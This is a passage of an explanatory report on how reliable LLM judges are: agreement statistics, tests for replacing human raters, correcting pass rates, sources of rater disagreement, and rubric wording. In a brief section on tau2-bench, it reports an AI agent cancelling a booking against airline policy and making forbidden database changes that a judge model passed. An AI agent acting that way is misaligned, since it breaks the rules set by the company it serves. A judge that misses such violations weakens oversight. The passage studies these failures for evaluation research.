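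The other common standard is a set of labels that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They also wrote that the divisions were arbitrary, which papers quoting the labels often leave out.

The two standards conflict. A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" by Landis and Koch's labels but too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts in ten studies, which could be summarized as either "substantial agreement" or "tentative conclusions only".

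A fixed cut-off is also stricter for some data than for others. If two raters each pass half of all replies, a kappa of 0.80 allows them to disagree on 10 percent. If both pass 90 percent, it allows disagreement on only 3.6 percent. Similar rates of agreement can also give very different kappas. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the two models closest to the human ratings matched them 79 percent of the time, but kappa between people and models was only 0.34 to 0.44. The healthcare review describes a study with 80 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.59. With two equally common grades, 80 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.60, so the gap could arise without the dominant category to which the review attributes it.

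### Comparing a judge with the people it would replace

Agreement between humans on the same items is a more meaningful standard for a judge than a fixed cut-off. In *EUDAIMONIA*, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the human annotators and 0.76 between pairs of annotators. That gap is small compared with the variation among the three human pairs, whose kappas ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 on 30 items each.

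A second round with 180 new items gave 0.65 for the judge and 0.73 for people, and was large enough to examine each criterion separately. Kappa for whether a response flattered the user was 0.44 for the judge and 0.76 for people. The judge did better than people on whether the chatbot was imitating human speech, with 0.65 against 0.47. Each human figure rests on only 20 items, so the exact values are uncertain. Even so, the overall comparison would be a poor guide for someone who mainly cared about flattery.

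Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this kind of comparison into a formal decision. Their test needs at least three people who have graded the same 50 to 100 items. It works like this:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, check whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people. Ties count for both.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well, and the share on which the person did.
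3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance.
4. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose two people pass a reply, a third fails it, and the judge passes it. When the test leaves out the person who failed it, the judge does better because it matches both remaining people, while the person left out matches neither. When the test leaves out someone who passed it, that person and the judge tie because they gave the same grade.

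The allowance reflects the higher cost of human grades. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, so a judge can win against an expert while doing worse, as long as its share is less than 20 percentage points behind. A claim that a judge "can replace experts" therefore rests on a test that was easier to pass because experts are expensive.

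At least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets, but success depended on the criterion. With images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on criteria about colour but struggled with criteria about shape.

This test requires the same people to grade every item, which large projects seldom arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It takes three human grades for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares alpha before and after. The judge passes if the bootstrap shows that alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, alpha can fall by up to 0.04.

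In the main experiment, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. On two datasets, the relative standard gave the opposite result from a fixed cut-off of 0.80. On a set of image captions, people's alpha was 0.87, and the best judge failed because it lowered alpha to 0.85. On restaurant reviews, people's alpha was 0.72, and every judge passed because each raised it, to between 0.77 and 0.79.

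One of the datasets contained images with known labels, so the test could be checked against the correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test on a task with clear answers, but the result may not hold for matters of taste.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 LLM judges with three experts on 1,994 answers. Both graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. The judges first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 reached it. The study then compared each judge's average kappa with the experts to the experts' average kappa with each other, which was 0.801. It called a judge "human-like" if its value was within one standard deviation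 of the human average, and "super-consistent" if it was above that range. The 23 human-like and 4 super-consistent judges made up the top tier.

The standard deviation is the weak point, because three experts form only three pairs and an estimate from so few values is very rough. A slightly different estimate would reclassify many judges. When Han and colleagues widened the limit to 1.5 standard deviations, the super-consistent group disappeared. Even with the original limit, one judge with a kappa of 0.804 counted as super-consistent while GPT-4.5, with 0.806, counted as human-like. The correlation step gives a clearer result. Nine judges passed it and still missed the top tier, so passing it is not enough to show top-tier agreement.

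In any of these tests, a judge can easily match people who barely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge giving random grades begins to pass their test once human alpha drops below 0.1, because the allowed loss grows with human disagreement. They advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which is far below Krippendorff's threshold. An alpha of 0.2 shows that people share some view of the items, but it doesn't show whether the rubric is clear enough to be useful.

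### Two kinds of error

A judge can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still give the wrong pass rate. Suppose half of all answers are good, and a judge passes 90 percent of the good answers and 30 percent of the bad ones. Its pass rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60 percent. A second judge passes 70 percent of the good answers and 10 percent of the bad ones, so its pass rate is 40 percent. Both judges are right on 80 percent of answers and have a kappa of 0.60 with the correct grades, but the first overstates the true pass rate of 50 percent by ten points and the second understates it by the same amount.

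The lenient judge's bias depends on how many answers are good:

| Truly good answers | Judge's pass rate | Correct verdicts | Kappa with correct grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 36 percent | 72 percent | 0.28 |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 80 percent | 0.60 |
| 75 percent | 75 percent | 85 percent | 0.60 |
| 95 percent | 87 percent | 89 percent | 0.34 |

When fewer than 75 percent of answers are good, the judge overstates the pass rate, because it passes more bad answers than it fails good ones. When more than 75 percent are good, it understates the rate. The judge also shrinks differences between systems. If one chatbot gives good answers 50 percent of the time and another 70 percent, the judge reports 60 and 72 percent, so a gap of 20 points becomes 12.

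Because of the prevalence problem, kappa in the last column falls from 0.60 to 0.34 as good answers become more common, even though the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate. The two error rates describe only the judge, but kappa also depends on the mix of answers in the sample. For pass-or-fail criteria, the judge's pass rates on good and bad answers are therefore worth reporting separately.

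Those two rates also make it possible to correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, apply a formula that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to correct for imperfect medical tests:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − pass rate on bad answers) / (pass rate on good answers − pass rate on bad answers)

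For the lenient judge, an observed pass rate of 60 percent gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, the correct figure.

In practice, the two rates have to be estimated from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have graded, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected result. With 100 good and 100 bad answers in the calibration set, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.41 to 0.59 for the example, no matter how many more answers the judge grades. The interval is so wide because the formula divides by 0.60, which magnifies every error. The divisor is smaller for judges that are worse at distinguishing good answers from bad, and it is 0 for a judge that passes both equally often.

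Using an LLM judge may not save human work once the results are corrected for the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of current judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. No judge was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the same number of human grades alone.

The correction still works if the new answers are better or worse overall than those in the calibration set, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same. Those rates might change, because a newer chatbot may make fewer but more convincing mistakes, and the judge could then pass more than 30 percent of its bad answers. The method also treats human grades as the truth, so if the calibration set's graders were too lenient, the corrected pass rate will be too high.

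## Where does disagreement between raters come from?

A low alpha shows that raters disagree, but not why. Each source of disagreement has a different remedy, and rewriting the rubric helps with only some of them.

| Source | Example | Does rewriting the rubric help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | "Gives a reason" doesn't specify whether a false reason counts | Yes |
| Hard or incomplete items | A user asks whether next year is a leap year, but the transcript has no date | Only by fixing what to do in such cases |
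| Different standards | One rater accepts a one-line explanation, while another always wants more | Partly, if it adds examples of what passes |
| Careless error | A rater miscounts the sentences in a reply | Very little |
| Random variation in a judge | A judge passes a reply, then fails it when run again | Very little, except on close calls |

A new rule for incomplete items can improve agreement without making the grades more accurate. If the rubric requires raters to fail every reply to an undated question, they will agree, but nobody will know which replies were right. A rule that picks one of several defensible grades for an item can also improve agreement without improving accuracy.

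### Splitting up the variation

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much each source contributes. It splits the variance of a set of scores (roughly, their average squared distance from the mean) into parts. In the simplest version, these are differences between items, differences between raters, and a remainder.

Suppose two raters score four replies from 1 to 10:

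| Reply | Rater A | Rater B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| **Average** | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Rater A's average is one point above the overall average, and rater B's is one point below. If they differed only in strictness, reply 1 would get 4 from A and 2 from B. It got 5 and 1, which leaves remainders of +1 and −1. Reply 2 has remainders of −1 and +1, and the other two replies have none.

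- Remainder: the squared remainders add up to 4. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 3 gives a variance of 1.33.
- Raters: the variance of the two raters' averages is 2.00. Part of that comes from the remainder, averaged over four replies, so we subtract 1.33/4 and get 1.67.
- Items: the variance of the four replies' averages is 4.33. Subtracting 1.33/2, because each average covers two raters, gives 3.67.

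The total is 6.67, of which items account for 55 percent, raters for 25 percent and the remainder for 20 percent. Estimates from two raters and four replies are very rough, but the arithmetic is the same for larger samples.

Alpha doesn't separate the last two parts. With interval distance, it is 0.45 for these scores. If we add two points to each of B's scores to cancel the difference in strictness, alpha rises to 0.77. The remaining disagreement is about particular replies, so adding the same number of points to all of a rater's scores won't remove it.

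The remaining disagreement also has more than one source. Rater B may have a settled objection to reply 1, or may have made a mistake. One round of grading can't distinguish the two, but a second round can help, because a settled objection would reappear and a mistake probably would not. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on how large benchmarks need to be, therefore relies on three runs of each judgement.

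Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times each, which was enough to split the remainder:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essays and their topics | 60.2 percent |
| Overall strictness of each judge | 16.7 percent |
| Judges' differing views of particular essays or topics | 15.3 percent |
| Variation between runs | 7.8 percent |

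Judges evidently apply different standards even when they share a rubric. The average scores of the strictest and most lenient of the 12 judges were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000. On a set of English essays, the judges' averages spread over 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent.

Adjusting the scores afterwards helped more. Sunkavalli measured each judge's average gap from human scores on 100 essays and corrected for it. On other essays, this reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the correction shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't fix errors that vary from essay to essay.

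### What physicians disagree about

Among physicians, strictness seems to matter much less. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical chatbots. Each of the 29,511 cases consists of a conversation, a chatbot's reply and one of 34 criteria, which usually two physicians marked as met or not met. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

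Which physician gave the verdict accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance in verdicts, and which criterion was being judged accounted for 15.8 percent. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8 percent. Excluding the votes of seven physicians with unusual pass rates lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the disagreement by attributing the remainder to physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and to chance. Their analysis has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences in quality. If both physicians pass one reply and fail another on the same criterion, the verdicts vary even though the physicians agree.

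The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of the true share. For pass-or-fail grades, the variance within a case is half the probability that two raters differ, or about 0.22 / 2 = 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 60 percent of it.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in disagreement among physicians, depending on the measure. They conclude that better rubrics alone will not overcome the limit on agreement.

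However, a small share of variance can correspond to a useful difference. On the simplest measure, the criterion accounted for 3.9 percent of the variance, which implies that disagreement rates across criteria have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points around an average of 23 percent. Physicians would disagree in about 14 percent of cases on a criterion one standard deviation better than average. Bringing every criterion down to that rate would remove over a third of the disagreement.

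Wording probably explains only part of that spread, since the criteria also cover different subjects, from emergency referrals to expressions of uncertainty. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced more disagreement than factual ones, but the effect was small. The study compared existing criteria without rewriting any, so it can't show how much rewriting one would help.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The disagreement rate was 28.0 percent when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, and 13.2 percent when it contained no uncertainty. The rate was 13.4 percent when the only uncertainty was in the medicine, so physicians could agree on how to grade a reply even when the medical answer was unsettled.

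If raters had disagreed no more often on the incomplete conversations than on the rest, the overall disagreement rate in this group of 8,526 cases would have been about 13 percent instead of 19. This estimate is optimistic because the incomplete conversations may differ in other ways, including which criteria apply to them. Still, it suggests that completing them could help about as much as improving the criteria. That wouldn't always be appropriate, since some of these conversations test whether a chatbot asks for the missing information.

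No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement is due to chance, though it could be a large share. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For one borderline diagnosis, they repeated their own verdict only 53 percent of the time.

### When a judge disagrees with itself

Repeating the test is much easier with LLM judges. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on the same summaries and conversations, and the table lists the resulting alphas alongside accuracy. Accuracy is the share of summaries on which a judge matched the human label, calculated separately for summaries that were consistent and inconsistent with their source, then averaged.

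| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1 percent | 61.4 percent | 58.4 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8 percent | 72.3 percent | 69.3 percent |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4 percent | 80.6 percent | 79.2 percent |

In a third task, the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. DeepSeek and Qwen repeated their scores fairly well for coherence and consistency but very poorly for fluency, so self-agreement depends on the criterion as well as the model. Adding worked examples to the summary prompt or asking the judge to reason step by step didn't help; alpha fell by less than 0.02 each time.

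Turning sampling off, so that the model always picks the most probable next word, stops its verdicts from changing between runs but doesn't make them more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it hurts performance. The loss was at most 0.7 percentage points compared with a single sampled run, which is about the usual difference between runs, and 1.4 to 3.0 points compared with a majority vote. A majority vote can correct an occasional mistake, whereas a judge without sampling repeats the same verdict even when it is wrong.

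Newer judges give more consistent verdicts when rerun. Norman and colleagues tested 16 models at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness, and found an average repeatability of 0.94 on a set of everyday questions and 0.91 on a harder set. Small differences in how the provider's computers process a request can still change a verdict. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's usual one fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for one model, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for the other. The order of the answers still varied, which may explain some of the remaining differences.

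Lowering the temperature barely changes how strict a judge is. In Sunkavalli's tests, it removed 38 to 100 percent of the variation between runs, depending on the judge, but moved no judge's average score by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

### Stable verdicts, wrong answers

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares an LLM judge with a benchmark's own scoring on 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated airline and shop customers. The benchmark's scoring compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each episode from the conversation and a log of the agent's actions. It repeated its verdict on 98.2 percent of episodes but matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 percent.

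In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a booking, and the agent cancelled it even though the airline's rules didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. The judge often made this kind of error, passing 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed. It failed only 17 of the other 1,153.

The judge thus passed about 96 percent of all episodes, so both agreement figures need to be corrected for chance. A judge that passed episodes at random at that rate would repeat its verdict about 90 percent of the time. The correction reduces the judge's self-agreement from 98.2 percent to a kappa of about 0.8. Its kappa with the benchmark's scoring is only 0.07, so its verdicts carried almost no information about which episodes the benchmark would fail.

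Human labels for 120 of the episodes mostly supported the benchmark's scoring. The benchmark agreed with people on whether the agent had handled the request correctly about 82 percent of the time, while the judge agreed with them 58 percent of the time. The judge also passed all 11 episodes in which people found that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database.

The judge had made those decisions without seeing the company's rules, so Im added them to the prompt. It still passed all 11 forbidden changes. With the full conversation, which the software had previously shortened, it passed 10 without the rules and 11 with them. The rules did change the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without them, it passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes and failed 11 of 55 fully correct episodes. With them, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but failed 40 of the 55 correct episodes. Giving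 a judge the missing information is therefore not enough, because the judge also has to apply it properly.

### Telling the sources apart

Grading the same items more than once shows how much a rater's verdicts vary at random. For an LLM judge, three runs are usually enough to see whether this variation is a serious problem. People can regrade a few items after some time has passed. If the verdicts hardly change, the disagreement has another cause.

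Detecting a difference in standards requires a second rater. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that verdicts from one judge under one prompt contain no variation between raters, so no statistic can identify the judge's own errors from them. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in three runs for 94 percent of items, but alpha between it and another judge was only 0.63. A rater who scores consistently lower by a similar amount is probably stricter, but if each rater scores higher on some items, they disagree about particular items.

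For a fixed budget, it is often better to vary the judge than to repeat it, because repetition averages out a judge's random variation but not its consistent errors. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this with simulated scores from three models and four wordings of the same rubric. Each combination of model and wording gave consistent scores across runs, with an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. But reliability for ranking answers was only 0.74 once differences between models and wordings counted as error. Averaging five runs of one combination raised it to 0.78, while averaging one run from each of the three models raised it to 0.87. The exact figures depend on the variances Kishore chose for the simulation.

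Measuring agreement separately for each criterion helps locate the problem. If raters disagree about one criterion across many replies, its wording is the first thing to examine. If they disagree about one reply on several criteria, the reply may be hard to grade or lack context. Careless errors tend to be scattered across replies and criteria, and raters usually correct them once someone points them out.

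When raters disagree, their written reasons can show why. If two raters cite the same sentence and draw opposite conclusions, they probably read the criterion differently or have different standards. If one rater overlooked a sentence that the other cited, a clearer criterion won't help.

One of Im's cases shows how useful the reasons can be. A separate model had to approve the agent's changes to the database, and it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times. From the second rejection on, its reason was that nothing in the conversation confirmed that the order was still pending. The order's record contained that fact 950 characters in, but the software that prepared the evidence had passed on only the first 800. Someone who saw only the rejections might have rewritten the approval rule instead of fixing the software.

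A judge's stated reason may not be the real cause of its verdict, so it is worth testing. When the stated reason is missing text, the test is to restore the text and run the judge again. If the verdict doesn't change, the missing text wasn't the only problem.

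## Which ways of writing a rubric make judges agree with people?

To test a rubric's wording, researchers can have a judge grade the same items with two versions and see which grades are closer to people's. Huynh and colleagues did this using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to grade student essays on three topics and chatbot replies to 50 instructions. Both models date from 2024, so the results are a better guide to which choices can matter than to how much they matter with current judges.

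They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of items. If a judge and a person rank the same essay higher in 75 percent of pairs and disagree on the other 25 percent, tau is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Their version also adjusts for ties. Like other correlations, tau is unaffected by a constant difference in strictness.

People had graded with the original rubrics. The judges graded each criterion in three ways:

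- Together: all the criteria in one request.
- Separate: one request per criterion.
- Edited: one request per criterion, plus three graded examples (strong, middling and weak) and, for essays, more background on how to grade them.

| Average tau with people | Together | Separate | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, essays | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Llama, essays | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, instructions | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
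| Llama, instructions | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The essay rows are averages over 13 criteria. Huynh and colleagues used bootstrap intervals to decide which differences were significant, but they report only the decisions.

### Examples and background

Adding examples and background to the rubric significantly raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 essay criteria, by 0.01 to 0.11. Llama's agreement rose significantly on two criteria and fell on three. Because the edited rubric added both examples and background, the experiment can't show which of them helped GPT-4o.

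On the instruction task, the examples made little difference to either judge. Huynh and colleagues point out that these examples were less relevant than the essay examples, which answered the same assignment as the essay being graded and were subject to the same criteria. The instruction examples came with yes-or-no questions about a different instruction from the one being judged.

Explanations may matter as much as the examples they accompany. The original holistic essay rubrics had 10 to 18 examples. Cutting the examples to three lowered GPT-4o's tau on the two topics whose examples came with explanations, from 0.44 to 0.39 on one and by less than 0.01 on the other. Tau rose from 0.63 to 0.64 on the third topic, whose examples had no explanations. The topics differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

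Results with newer judges are also mixed. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' chemistry answers against 27 pass-or-fail criteria. Adding five graded examples raised its accuracy on 819 verdicts from 78.0 to 80.7 percent, correcting 54 errors but introducing 32. In their chatbot test set, removing the examples lowered exact agreement with the reference labels by 0.6 points for Gemini and 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each version only once, so chance could account for differences this small.

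The choice of examples can itself cause errors. A judge that sees four passes and one fail may infer that most answers pass, so Rao and Callison-Burch balance passes and fails in the examples.

A criterion can also include an example. The leap-year rubric might include "gives a true reason, such as that 2100 is not divisible by 400". Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that short examples like this made judges agree more with human graders on *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for AI research assistants with 2,593 criteria written by people.

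### When a model expands the rubric

Sharma and colleagues also had a language model elaborate the criteria, and this reduced agreement with people by 15 to 20 percent. If the added details are not what people had in mind, the judge grades a different quality, even though the longer criterion may look more precise.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study. They asked a model to refine rubrics by adding an expert persona, concrete rules and examples of edge cases. They then measured each judge's error, defined as the average distance between its scores and the experts' scores, as a share of the scale. On a test of whether chatbots had carried out harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 10 percent with the original rubric and 44 percent with the refined one. Three of the other four judges also had an error of 44 percent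 with the refined rubric, which suggests that it caused them all to make the same mistake. On student essays, the refined rubric made little difference to most judges.

A more restrained rewrite seems harmless. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite rubrics once for clarity and told it not to add requirements. Five judges, all newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, then graded news summaries, medical conversations and casual dialogues. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three. For the summaries, the change in tau was 0.000, with a 95 percent interval from −0.016 to 0.015. The rewrite didn't help either, so a model's edits need checking against human grades even when they read well.

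### Score descriptions and scale points

Leaving out the criteria lowers agreement with people more than most changes of wording do. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges score answers from 1 to 5. The full prompt contained both criteria written by people, with a description of each score, and a reference answer that deserved a 5. They also tested prompts with one or both of these removed. The table gives the correlation between the judges' scores, averaged over five runs, and people's scores.

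| Prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Criteria only | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Reference answer only | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The weaker judge's agreement with people fell more each time. GPT-4o's agreement with itself hardly changed, with an alpha of about 0.9 in all four versions, so someone who only reran the judge would not have noticed that its agreement with people had dropped.

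Not every score needs a description, however. When Yamauchi and colleagues described only scores 1 and 5, the judges matched people at least as well as when all five scores had descriptions. The researchers did not test whether human raters could also do without descriptions of scores 2 to 4.

Asking the judge to reason before scoring helped mainly when the rubric was incomplete. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.42 to 0.49 when GPT-4o had neither criteria nor a reference answer, but made almost no difference when it had both.

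Evidence on the number of scale points is harder to interpret. *DRBench Pro* (2026), another benchmark for AI research assistants, compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 verdicts, each either "satisfied" or one of two lower grades. All three judges agreed better with the labels when the two lower grades counted as one. Sharma and colleagues had reported the same trend.

Part of that gain is arithmetic. If a person gives the middle grade on a three-point scale and the judge gives the lowest, merging those two grades removes the disagreement without making either rater more accurate. A better test would have one group of raters grade with two options from the start and another with three.

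A scale with fewer grades also carries less information. If partial credit matters for the final score, a three-point scale may be more useful than a two-point scale, even if it produces more disagreement.

### One criterion at a time

Sending each criterion in a separate request is supposed to reduce the halo effect between criteria. On the essays, this significantly improved Llama's agreement with people on 11 of the 13 criteria and never significantly reduced it. GPT-4o's agreement improved on six criteria and fell on four.

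The effect was much larger on the instruction task, where tau rose from 0.17 to about 0.45 for both judges. The judges strongly favoured "yes" when they received all the yes-or-no questions about a reply together, but their mix of answers was closer to people's when they were asked each question separately.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing public-sector chatbots in Singapore. In a test on 108 answers with 14 criteria, judges also did substantially worse when one prompt covered several criteria. The tool now uses a separate prompt for each custom criterion.

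Dev and colleagues instead recommend putting the whole rubric in a single request by default, and report that this cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points. But they compared it with two weaker judges, GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus (an older open model trained for grading), which also used a single rubric. The gain therefore comes mainly from using a better model and is little evidence about rubrics.

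Their comparisons within the same model are more informative. In one test, judges graded 48 biology answers against lists of 1 to 22 required items, checking either all the items in one request or each item in a separate request.

| Average error, share of scale | Whole list | One item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26 percent | 16 percent |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 percent | 15 percent |
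| GPT-4.1 mini | 15 percent | 14 percent |
| GPT-4o | 13 percent | 15 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 percent | 14 percent |

The three smaller models improved and the two larger ones got slightly worse. Only Haiku's change clearly exceeds the margin of error, but the pattern makes sense if smaller models have more trouble handling a long list. In a second test, on AI agents ordering DNA sequences, all five models did better with the whole list.

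Scoring each criterion in a separate request therefore seems most useful for weaker judges and long lists of yes-or-no questions. But it costs more, since a rubric with 20 criteria needs 20 requests for every reply.

### Overall grades or separate ones

Splitting a quality into parts changes what the judge grades, unlike splitting up the requests. Huynh and colleagues expected analytic rubrics to work better, but the results depended on the rubric and the judge.

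One essay topic had a complicated holistic rubric that combined elaboration, organization, fluency and awareness of the audience on a six-point scale. GPT-4o's tau with people was only 0.44 on the overall grade for that topic, and it did better on four of the five separate criteria. The other two topics had simpler holistic rubrics. GPT-4o's tau was 0.70 and 0.63 on their overall grades, and it did worse on all eight separate criteria. Splitting a rubric into separate criteria may therefore help when an overall grade requires too many decisions at once. Llama, however, agreed with people better on the overall grade than on 12 of the 13 separate criteria. The comparison is rough for both judges because different people gave the overall and separate grades.

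On the instruction task, both judges agreed more with people's overall scores than with their yes-or-no answers. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.54 for the overall scores and 0.46 for the yes-or-no answers. This comparison probably understates agreement on the yes-or-no questions, because people answered yes or no while the judge gave probabilities between 0 and 1. When one rater uses two grades and the other uses many, ties limit tau to about 0.71, even if the judge scores every "yes" above every "no".

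A clinical study, *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), shows more directly that the best level of detail depends on the quality being graded. Six physicians graded 300 answers to patients' questions, both as a whole and sentence by sentence, with three physicians per answer. The table shows kappa between the physicians' grades on a three-point scale.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
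|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Does it mention risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A physician can often check a sentence for errors without reading the rest of the answer, but the sentence's relevance depends on the surrounding text. The kappa of 0.90 needs some caution because nearly all the sentences were rated correct. Bologna and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes chance would spread grades evenly over the scale, so it stays high when nearly every grade is the same.

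GPT-4o benefited less from the finer instructions. On the three-point scale, they increased its agreement with the physicians on correctness and risks but reduced it on relevance. When the researchers converted the sentence grades into a single pass or fail for each answer, the finer instructions reduced agreement on all three criteria.

Under their correctness rule, a single incorrect sentence fails the whole answer, which magnifies a judge's small errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5 percent of correct sentences, and its errors are independent. If a correct answer has six sentences, the chance that the judge flags none of them is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent, so it fails about 26 percent of such answers.

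Huynh and colleagues also compared essays using a strict rule that ranked one essay above another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. An essay with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3 would not beat one with 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, although most readers would prefer the first. On the topic with the complicated rubric, GPT-4o's separate grades, combined this way, had a tau of 0.28 with people's overall scores, compared with 0.44 for its own overall grade. On the other topics, the two taus differed by less than 0.05.

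They blame the strict rule for the loss but didn't try a weighted average or any other rule on the same grades. Some of the gap could come from the criteria, which don't cover everything in the holistic rubric.

### Negative wording

A criterion can describe either a strength or a fault, and a judge may confuse which one earns a pass. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a criterion's wording affects the verdict regardless of the reply. They trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts on HealthBench from the criterion alone. Its accuracy, averaged over the two verdicts, was 80 to 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for always guessing the more common verdict. Words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet.

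That doesn't prove the wording caused the verdicts. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, and the harder criteria may happen to contain more negative words.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge one reply written to meet it and another written to violate it. The judge, a small open model called Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the right verdict on both replies in 38 percent of 493 pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

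In the second test, they kept the reply and reversed the criterion. The judge changed its verdict in only 17 percent of cases for one model's replies and 32 percent for another's. Usually it marked both the original and the reversed criterion as unmet. That can be correct, since a reply that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". The first test is better evidence that this judge's verdicts depended too little on what it was grading. A stronger judge might do much better.

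Han and Kim found a case that shows how a negative criterion can mislead a more recent judge. One HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In outline, it reads:

1. Does the reply ask follow-up questions to get more information? If yes, fail.
2. Does the reply say what further information would help? If yes, fail.
3. If both steps pass, mark the criterion as met. Otherwise, mark it as not met.

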